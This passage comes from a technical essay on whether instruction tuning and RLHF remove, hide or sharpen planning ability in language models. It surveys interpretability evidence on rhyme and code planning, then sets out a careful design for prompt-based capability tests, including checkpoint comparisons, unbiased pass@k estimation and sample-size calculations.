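These scores don't show which stage of training produced the gain. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for o1's reasoning, but it hasn't released o1's base model or any checkpoint from before that training. The base model may already have been better at planning than GPT-4's. Its pretraining data may have included PlanBench problems, which were already public, and OpenAI may have fine-tuned it on planning examples. o1 also writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain could come from using an existing ability more fully. Its success therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5 had any planning ability before RLHF, or whether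 RLHF reduced it.

DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison. The company released the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and of R1-Zero, which it trained from that base model by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Researchers could measure what reinforcement learning added by giving both models the same disguised Blocksworld problems and sampling many answers from each. The base model's prompts would include solved examples.

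## Evidence of planning inside base and tuned models

A model can plan towards the wrong goal and answer wrongly, or answer correctly without planning, for example by recognising a familiar chess position. Test scores can't distinguish these cases, so some researchers study the numbers a network computes as it writes. Internal signs of planning should be weaker in the tuned model than in the base model if tuning destroys the ability to look ahead, but they should remain if tuning only changes which answers the model tends to give.

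In these studies, planning means representing a future token or sound and letting it influence the words that lead up to it, not writing a valid sequence of actions.

### Reading and changing hidden states

For each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. The final version determines the next token. The model can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention.

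Probes, like the one Li and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B, can show that a hidden state contains information, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later, but not that the model uses that information.

Single numbers in a model's hidden state rarely mean anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night".

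Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its hidden state and checking whether the generated text changes. In steering, they add or subtract a feature, or the average difference in hidden states between two groups of prompts. In patching, they replace a hidden state with one from another prompt.

### Information about later tokens

Early studies mostly tried to predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's hidden states. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this with single hidden states from GPT-J-6B, an open base model. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's own later output more than 48% of the time. Hidden states can therefore contain information about later tokens before a model is tuned.

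*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a model's current computation could help it predict later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because later tokens will need it. In "breadcrumbs", what it computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones. Only pre-caching resembles planning. The study found little of it in GPT-2 but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, where pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that directly served the next token.

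The training task also matters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding held a good deal of information about later tokens.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict the structure and content of a chat model's whole response, and found that the probes did better on larger models within a family. The paper treats this predictability as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting needs no plan.

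Hanna and Ameisen tested the objection by asking models to continue a story with a new animal. For some models, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced that token's hidden states, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other animal in under 10% of cases. The hidden states the probe used therefore did not control the choice, though the information may also have been present at other tokens, which the swap left unchanged.

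### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku went further by changing the hidden state. For the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Without intervention, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two lines differ from the fourth word on, so the features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

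As Maar and colleagues point out, this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from Haiku, a closed model, so outsiders can't check them. Haiku is also tuned, and the researchers had no base version to compare it with. The study shows that a tuned model can plan a rhyme, but not whether tuning created, strengthened or weakened that ability.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models. In the larger models of all three families tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then patched in hidden states from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright". For the largest model in each family, the table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the states were replaced at all layers.

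| Model | States replaced at the last word of line one | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The Qwen and Llama models also had this information there, but they kept using the rhyme word itself. Replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word is much like replacing the word, so changing the second line's rhyme this way is weak evidence of a plan. A model could produce the same result without planning if it used the earlier rhyme word only when it reached the end of the second line.

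In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads (units that fetch information from earlier tokens) carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 1 or 2% is too large to be sampling error.

### Two conditions for a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues, turned the idea behind the Haiku experiment into a test that they could apply to many prompts. A feature counts as a planning feature if it meets two conditions:

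- **Future-token encoding.** The feature is active at an earlier token and, when translated directly into words, favours a specific token that the model writes later.
- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later one from the output.

If a feature favours the later token but makes a difference only immediately before it, the researchers call this improvisation.

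In one coding task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. Python counts from zero, so the correct code ends in "x[1]". Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name, eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The "1" never appeared, and the program failed its tests. The researchers think the model wrote the comma because it was going to specify the second item.

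Testing every feature this way would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, which makes roughly 42 million combinations for a prompt of 100 tokens. Nainani and colleagues narrowed the search in stages:

1. They found a set of 20,000 to 30,000 active features that could recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token with all the others switched off.
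2. They kept the features that favoured some later token and grouped those that favoured the same one at the same place. A group had about 50 members on average.
3. They suppressed each group as a whole and checked for precursor influence.
4. For groups that passed, they worked backwards to find the earliest point at which suppression still removed the later token.

They left a case unclassified if the later token already appeared in the prompt, since the model might be copying it. They did the same if suppression produced nonsense, since it might have damaged the model more generally.

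Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where information about sounds combined with information about compulsion from "had to grab". The model apparently chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But the test detects only plans for a specific token, so a model that had planned the sound without choosing a word could also have failed it.

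### Base and tuned Gemma on the same coding tasks

The researchers examined the first 60 tasks that the tuned Gemma-2-2B solved from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and could classify 24 of them. The tuned model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

One of the base model's failures illustrates what tuning may have changed. The task was to give the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which gives 10 for three layers. The base model wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 5. Like the tuned model, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula, but it also had features for a minus sign, which isn't in that formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

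The base model evidently had both the right formula and a competing one. This is consistent with sharpening, in which tuning makes the model more likely to use the better plan. The case would be stronger with a control in which researchers left the hidden states alone and only forbade the model to print a minus sign. If the model then got stuck partway through the wrong formula, that would suggest that the suppressed features had influenced its earlier choice of formula. If it switched to the correct formula anyway, the minus-sign features need not have been a plan.

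The search's estimate of where the plan begins is also doubtful. It traces the tuned model's "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. The task description starts with "Write a function to", so "find" almost certainly comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the features at "find" couldn't have reflected which formula the task needed. Features at later tokens may still have held a real plan, but the earliest one looks more like a feature that makes the digit 2 more likely in general.

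The other failure, on a task that required arranging a list of digits into the largest possible number, fits sharpening less well. The tuned model had features for "sort" before it wrote its first line of code. The base model had features for "max" instead, never sorted the digits and failed. The researchers found no correct plan in the base model for tuning to strengthen. Sampling the base model many times might have produced one, but on the evidence of this task alone, tuning could have added the plan.

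### Does tuning refine planning without creating it?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The base model planned in many of the cases they examined, which counts against the claim that planning is entirely absent from base models, but the rest of their conclusion is less certain.

The base model's score on the planned tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 77%, because there were only 13 of them. Its worse performance on planned tasks than on improvised ones is probably not due to chance. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planned tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But planned tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

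A bigger problem is that the study used only tasks that the tuned model had solved, so the tuned model's score was 100% by design. Suppose the two models were equally good and each solved a random half of the hard tasks. The base model would then solve about half of the tasks that the tuned model solved, which is close to the 54% in the study. The gap therefore doesn't show that tuning improved anything. The selection also hides any erosion, because it excluded every task that the base model could plan and the tuned model could not. Running the search on tasks that the base model solved would show whether such losses exist.

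The feature dictionary creates a bias too. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders trained on the base model to both versions, so the dictionary might not contain a new kind of planning feature if tuning had created one. The method is best at finding plans that the tuned model shares with its base, which is what the researchers found.

Their dictionary also covered only the network's feed-forward units, not its attention heads. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention heads carried the rhyme to the line break, and Ma and Rui got no effect from patching the feed-forward units there. The search might therefore have missed a similar plan in Gemma-2-2B. Any difference between the two versions comes from all of Google's instruction tuning, of which RLHF may be only a part.

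### Larger comparisons in 2026

Maar and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of 11 open models, and also tested the tuned Qwen3-32B. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states from 85 first lines, then used the differences between these averages to steer a model from one sound to another. After a first line that ended in "brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain", so the wording changed before the final word.

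To test whether the second line prepares for its rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word, then had each model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If a model supplies an "-ick" word more often than chance, the line must lead towards that sound even when the model can't see the word "brick". Every model passed this test. The tuned versions rhymed more often than their base versions and generally scored higher on the planning measures too.

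Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, but success there is the weakest evidence of planning. Steering at the line break worked well in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so tuning neither created nor removed this way of carrying a rhyme forward in those two models. However, when the researchers stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, it could still rhyme by using the rhyme word.

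Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the tuned Qwen3 models. When they steered the models towards a new rhyme, the larger ones produced it about 40% of the time. But the words the steered models wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models had a target but did little to prepare for it. The researchers' method for finding rhyme features missed some, so the steering may have been incomplete.

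Short sentences gave clearer results. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an", and "an" is right only if the next word will be something like "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active at that point and made "an" more likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often wrongly chose "a". Amplifying their weak planning features made "an" much more likely, so these models had part of the mechanism even where they failed the test.

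Hanna and Ameisen also gave the base versions two of these tests, but did not analyze their internal workings. At choosing between "a" and "an", the base models did slightly better than the tuned ones from 1.7 billion parameters up. The tuned models did much better on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" before it writes "1". The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after the researchers supplied the wrong verb, but on their own they often failed to choose the verb that the number required.

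This is some of the better evidence that tuning can improve looking ahead, because the base models already had the answer and failed only to prepare for it. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, since sentences with "a" and "an" resemble ordinary text and maths is a focus of instruction tuning. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning. In pretraining, the model gets the correct token even after a bad prediction, which also explains the star-graph failures. When a model has to continue from its own "there is", choosing the wrong verb harms the rest of its output.

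### More planning or more weight on rhymes

The higher rhyming scores of tuned models may not reflect better planning. A base model given the first line of a couplet may write a second line, but it may also end the poem, add a comment or start a new poem. Suppose it writes a second line half the time and 80% of those lines rhyme, so 40% of its outputs contain the rhyme. If tuning makes it always write the second line, the rate doubles to 80% with no change in how it plans. Tuning could also make a model choose its safest rhyme every time, which would raise its confidence without making it plan further ahead.

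Counting only real second lines would remove part of the problem, but the completion test needs a different correction. Each model completes its own lines, and tuned models write more predictable text, so a tuned model may more easily predict the last word of its line even if the line doesn't set up the rhyme any better. Having one base model complete the lines from both versions would make the scores comparable.

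Measures of steering have a similar weakness. Maar and colleagues recorded how often steering changed the model's preferred words in the second line, and how early. All their measures rose with rhyming success, so a model that rhymes more tends to look like a better planner. When they kept only cases in which the models rhymed reliably, the link weakened, especially for how early the changes began. A fairer test would therefore compare the base and tuned versions of a model on first lines where both rhyme equally often. If steering still changed the tuned version's wording earlier, extra weight on rhymes alone could not easily explain the difference.

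## How to design a prompt-based test

Studies of hidden states have covered rhymes, short sentences and small programs, but not whole plans. To find out whether a tuned model can still solve planning problems, researchers have to prompt it and score what it writes. A low score can have many causes besides a loss of ability, and a good test rules them out one at a time.

### Changed behaviour mistaken for lost ability

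In July 2023, a study appeared to show that GPT-4 had become unable to recognise prime numbers. Researchers asked its March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When the critics also tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but neither version could reliably tell primes from composites.

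In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the revised version of the original study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) added 500 composite numbers of their own. The table gives their results for GPT-4. The last column is for a prompt that didn't ask the model to think step by step.

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall | Overall, no step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
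| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 51.0% |

The March version does better here than in the critics' test, probably because the composite numbers were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics used only products of two primes above 30. The March version may have detected easy factors without being able to test numbers that lack them.

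The June version had also nearly stopped showing its working. Asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. Without that request, the accuracy gap was 9 points instead of 33, so most of the decline seems to come from the missing working. Researchers could have checked this by supplying the first step and letting the June version continue. If it had written out every step and still scored about 51%, a real loss of ability would have been more likely.

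The critique goes too far in assuming that chatbots get their abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning only brings out or suppresses those abilities. A test of whether fine-tuning erodes planning can't start from that assumption.

Planning tests that ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan is valid, can go wrong in the same way. They need equal numbers of valid and invalid plans, and a score that separates sensitivity from criterion. Sensitivity is how well the answers distinguish valid plans from invalid ones, and the criterion is the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied this method, which comes from psychology, to six open base models and their tuned versions. On average, tuning lowered sensitivity when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. When they judged whether negated statements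 were true, tuning raised the sensitivity of several models whose base versions had answered poorly. Probes could recover the truth of those statements from the hidden states of every model, so the base models had the information but failed to use it in their answers.

### Checkpoints from every stage

The test should compare versions of one model saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Without the middle version, a decline in planning ability caused by supervised fine-tuning could be mistaken for an effect of preference training. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the change in the authorship judgments occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

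Several open model families now include the necessary checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each series starts with a base model, followed by SFT, DPO and final "Instruct" versions. The last step includes reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which could hide a loss caused by DPO. The effect of preference training is therefore the difference between the SFT and DPO versions, not between the base model and the final one.

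The paper also records the exact snapshot of each model's files, so a later update can't change the model under test unnoticed, which is a risk with commercial chatbots.

All these families use DPO for preference training, so the results may not apply to models trained with a separate reward model, such as InstructGPT. The results may also depend on what the preferences favour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two series built from the same base model. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The preference data for Instruct deliberately encourages concise answers. If planning scores fell at the DPO stage in Instruct but not in Think, the preference for short answers would be a more likely cause than preference training in general.

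Researchers must also check what the base model was trained on. Olmo 3, for example, is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on another 100 billion, which deliberately include instructions and written reasoning. About 5% of the midtraining tokens come from Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and about 1% come from the examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated other material to demonstrate skills such as backtracking and working backwards from a goal.

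Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining with and without the instructions and reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average maths score from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved scores on every other group of base-model tests. A good planning score for the Olmo 3 base model would therefore not show that it had learned to plan from ordinary text. The test should also include the checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining, which the Allen Institute has released. Its training data may still contain some instructions and worked solutions from the web, but nobody selected them to prepare the model for tuning.

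### Formats and task demands

Every version of the model should get the same problems in four formats:

- **Document completion.** The prompt resembles a page of solved puzzles and stops where the next plan should begin.
- **Few-shot examples.** The prompt gives instructions and several solved problems before the new one.
- **Chat template.** The problem appears as a user's message, inside the markers that the model saw during chat training.
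- **Prefilled answer.** The researcher writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Step 1:", and the model continues.

Using a single format for every model would avoid the confusion in Slatton's chess comparison, but it can be just as misleading, as these made-up scores show.

| Model | Document completion | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 10% |
| Tuned | 15% | 38% |

A researcher who used only documents would conclude that tuning lowered the model's score by 25 points, while one who used only the chat template would conclude that tuning raised it by 28. If each model is tested in the format where it scores higher, the scores are 40% and 38%, so tuning has hardly changed what the model can do.

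Real models also differ in how they respond to prompt formats. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), models tuned for reasoning did worse on maths problems without the chat template. The paper notes that some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with no template.

Besides planning, a model asked to write a plan has to understand the request, keep to a format and stop at the right point. These extra requirements, which developmental psychologists call task demands, can hide an ability. For example, a child may understand a word months before saying it.

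*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for the same effect in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the models either had to write the answer to a reasoning problem or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In another, the researchers either asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical or directly compared the probabilities the models gave them.

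The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models, a statistically significant difference in three of the four kinds of task. At successive checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the less demanding methods detected abilities earlier in training. Hu and Frank tested no tuned models, but instruction tuning directly trains models to understand requests and keep to formats. A test that requires a written plan is therefore likely to underestimate the base model more than the tuned one, which would exaggerate any gain in planning ability from tuning or hide a loss.

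A planning test can lower these demands by adding a forced choice. Researchers can measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the valid or the invalid plan for the three-block problem, without having it generate text. Both plans use the same words, so neither gains an advantage from being shorter or using more common terms.

A model that guesses on a forced choice is right half the time, and recognising a valid plan is easier than finding one, so success doesn't prove that the model can plan. But if a base model consistently prefers valid plans yet can't write them, its failure to write them is poor evidence that it lacks the underlying knowledge.

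### The same prompt search for every model

Within each format, small changes in wording can greatly affect results, as they did for chess moves. Researchers should therefore search for good prompts, using the same number of candidate prompts and practice problems for every model. The prompts themselves can differ, because one that suits a chat model may confuse a base model. If researchers spend far more time on prompts for the tuned model than for the base model, the comparison measures their effort, which was a weakness of METR's test of GPT-4.

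Testing the starting model poorly can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that claimed to improve reasoning. Most reported a score for the starting model well below the one its developer or an independent evaluation had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those other evaluations. Better prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without any training.

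*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a set of maths problems when trained with random rewards, and 28.8 when trained with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain probably came from something the model could already do.

Chandak and colleagues' own comparison isn't completely fair, because it sets the trained models' published scores against baselines measured under other conditions. The trained models might also have scored higher under better conditions. To find out how much the training added, researchers would have to test both versions under the same conditions.

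Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several trained models. OpenRS3-1.5B, a small maths model, had a reported score of 46.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 but scored 29.7% under their standard conditions. They found no statistically significant gain over the model it was trained from. Reinforcement learning applied to Qwen2.5 base models still produced significant gains on several benchmarks.

The sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, changed scores by up to 15 points in their experiments. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. A pass@k test may need two temperatures, since a low one often suits a single answer and a higher one produces more varied attempts.

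A limit on answer length can also lower scores by cutting off answers. Researchers should set the limit high enough that this rarely happens for any model, and report how often it does.

The search for a prompt must use different problems from the final test, or it may select a prompt that scored well by chance. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 10%, and a researcher tries each on 100 problems. The best prompt will score about 16%, but on new problems it will score about 10%.

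The final report should give the scores of the best prompt and a typical prompt, along with the spread across all the candidates. A model that scores 40% with its best prompt and 38% with a typical one has a readily available skill. If the typical prompt scores 5%, the model has the same measured ability, but most users will never see it.

### New problems, scored by a program

A program can generate new Blocksworld problems and discard any that appear in public benchmarks. The problems should have enough blocks that a model could not memorise all the arrangements, but they should be easier than those in the 2023 tests, so that the base model can solve a fair number.

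With a fully open model, researchers can check whether the training data contains the test. Ettinger and colleagues searched the midtraining data for the benchmarks they used and found complete test sets in some sources. After they removed the matches, some scores fell substantially, including those for DROP and SQuAD. But the score rose on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that had leaked completely, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

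Contamination can distort a score in either direction. If a planning benchmark appears only in the fine-tuning data, memorisation may look like an ability that tuning created. The Olmo 3 contamination search covered only the developers' own benchmarks, so anyone using another planning benchmark would have to search the training data for it.

Half of the problems should use the ordinary names for blocks and actions, and the other half should use disguised ones. A model that has memorised typical plans will do well only on the first half. Disguised problems are also harder to read, so the test should include the PlanBench task of predicting the result of a given list of actions, to check whether the model has understood the disguised rules.

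A validator should then check every plan and put it into one of five groups:

1. The program can't find a plan in the answer.
2. The answer reached the length limit.
3. The plan contains an illegal action.
4. All the actions are legal, but the plan doesn't reach the goal.
5. The plan is valid.

Only the third and fourth groups are clearly planning errors. Answers that declare a solvable problem impossible belong in the first group, but researchers should count them separately because ChatGPT gave many in the 2023 tests.

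Chen and colleagues' programming test shows what can happen without such groups. The share of GPT-4's answers that would run as code fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. As the critique explains, the June version had started adding text around the code, and the test never checked whether the code was correct.

A more extreme case comes from the development of Olmo 3. When midtraining data included the special markers used in chats, the model began to produce those markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. When the data kept the same chat layout but used ordinary text instead of the special markers, the model scored 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop to 0 mainly to the scoring program's failure to find the answers.

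The program that extracts plans should therefore accept any clear wording. It should stop at the end of the first plan, because a base model may go on to invent another puzzle. It must not add a missing action or change the order of actions, since it would then be doing part of the planning.

### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

Researchers should take many samples per problem from each model and compare pass@k over a range of k, because one answer per problem can't show whether a model has lost an ability or only uses it less often.

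The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to take n samples, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. On average, this gives too low a value when k is greater than 1. An unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and n is at least k. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct answer and the estimate is 1.

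Suppose a model solves a problem once in 20 samples, and we want to estimate pass@10. A group of 10 chosen at random from the 20 includes the correct answer half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. The obvious method, which treats the observed 5% success rate as the true rate, gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40.

The second method is unbiased because any 10 of the 20 independent samples form a fair set of 10 attempts, and the formula averages over all such sets. The first method is biased low because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then levels off, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

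The test's score is the average of the estimates over all the problems. A program that chooses legal moves at random should attempt each problem as many times as the model does, to show how much of a high pass@k could be luck.

### How many problems the test needs

A small test can miss a serious loss. If each model gives one answer to each problem, and the two models attempt different problems, the number of problems per model is roughly

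n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after training. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would show a difference between equally good models 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Problems per model |
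|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

In both rows, the model loses half of its successes, but detecting the loss in the second row requires 11 times as many problems. The 2023 Blocksworld tests used 600 problems, too few to reliably detect even a drop in success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Giving both models the same problems usually reduces the number of problems needed. Suppose that, out of every 100 problems, training makes the model fail 7 it would otherwise have solved and solve 2 it would otherwise have failed. The success rate again falls from 10% to 5%, but about 280 problems are now enough, because problems that both models solve or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

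Extra samples can't fully replace extra problems. If a model with a 1% success rate solves every problem about once in a hundred attempts, 47 problems with 100 samples each are about as informative as 4,700 problems with one. If it instead solves 1% of the problems every time, those 47 problems will probably include none that it can solve. Treating the 4,700 answers as independent would then make the result look far more certain than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging each problem's results over repeated runs and comparing the averages problem by problem.

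They also show how unreliable small tests are. On benchmarks with 30 or 40 problems, a single problem changes the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in sampling, gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend at least 30 repeated runs for tests of this size.

With four formats and several checkpoints, some differences will look significant by chance, so researchers should choose the main comparison before they see any results. For the question about RLHF, that would be the SFT version against the DPO version, each with its best prompt.

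### Testing for recovery

If no prompt gets the tuned model to plan well, a small amount of fine-tuning may. Researchers could train separate copies of the model on 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 solved planning problems and test each copy on new ones. But an improvement alone doesn't show that the model still had the skill, because the examples may have taught it from scratch.

The test therefore needs a control model that is known to lack the skill and is trained on the same examples as the tuned model. An early pretraining checkpoint from the same family could serve. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the release of thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can look for one that fails the planning test in every format, including the forced choice. If the tuned model needs 50 examples to reach a given score and the control needs 1,250, the tuned model probably kept much of the skill.

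An early checkpoint is also likely to learn any task more slowly than the tuned model. To correct for this, both models should learn a second task that neither has seen, such as sorting words by made-up rules. If the tuned model learns to plan 25 times as fast as the control but learns the second task 5 times as fast, only the remaining factor of 5 (25 divided by 5) suggests a retained planning skill.

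Another copy of the tuned model could train only on single-move problems, which teach the format but hardly any planning. If that copy can then write valid six-move plans, the format was the obstacle. The base model should get the full training as well. If the tuned model still does worse than the base model after the same number of examples, it may have lost something that the examples didn't replace.

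The format of the training prompts needs care, since fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess worked less well in one format than in another. The choice of test problems also matters. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about who had written news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages became worse than chance. Tests of a model trained on ordinary Blocksworld problems should therefore also include longer plans, disguised names and a second domain, such as package delivery. Improvement on these additional tests would suggest that the training had restored a general skill, while improvement only on problems like the training examples could be narrow new learning.

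Fast relearning does not prove that the whole skill survived. A model may retain the legal moves but have lost the ability to combine them, and retaining the moves alone would let it learn faster than the control.

### Reading the results

Failing to elicit an ability never proves that a model lacks it. If a model fails in 3,000 independent attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below 0.1%, but another prompt might still work. GPT-4o seemed bad at chess until someone had it repeat the game record. The same limit applies to claims that RLHF eroded an ability, because they depend on failing to find the ability in the tuned model.

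The table below gives the explanation that best fits each pattern. Researchers should apply it separately to easy and hard problems, since training may improve a model's short plans but damage its long ones. "Fails" means the model does no better than random legal moves in any format, even over many samples. The control is the early checkpoint.

| Base model | Tuned model | Light fine-tuning | Best explanation |
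|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Neither model learns faster than the control | Absent |
| Solves many problems | Fails | The tuned model learns no faster than the control | Lost |
| Solves many problems | Fails with ordinary prompts but succeeds with others | Not needed | Hidden |
| Solves many problems | Fails | The tuned model learns much faster than the control | Hidden from the prompts tried, perhaps with some damage |
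| Solves many problems on the first try | Rarely succeeds on the first try, but matches the base model over many samples | Not needed | Hidden, because training made correct plans less frequent |
| Rarely succeeds on the first try, but often does over many samples | Succeeds much more often on the first try, with little change over many samples | Not needed | Sharpened |
| Fails | Solves many problems | The base model learns no faster than the control | Created by tuning |
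| Fails | Solves many problems | The base model learns much faster than the control | Hidden in the base model, and brought out by tuning |
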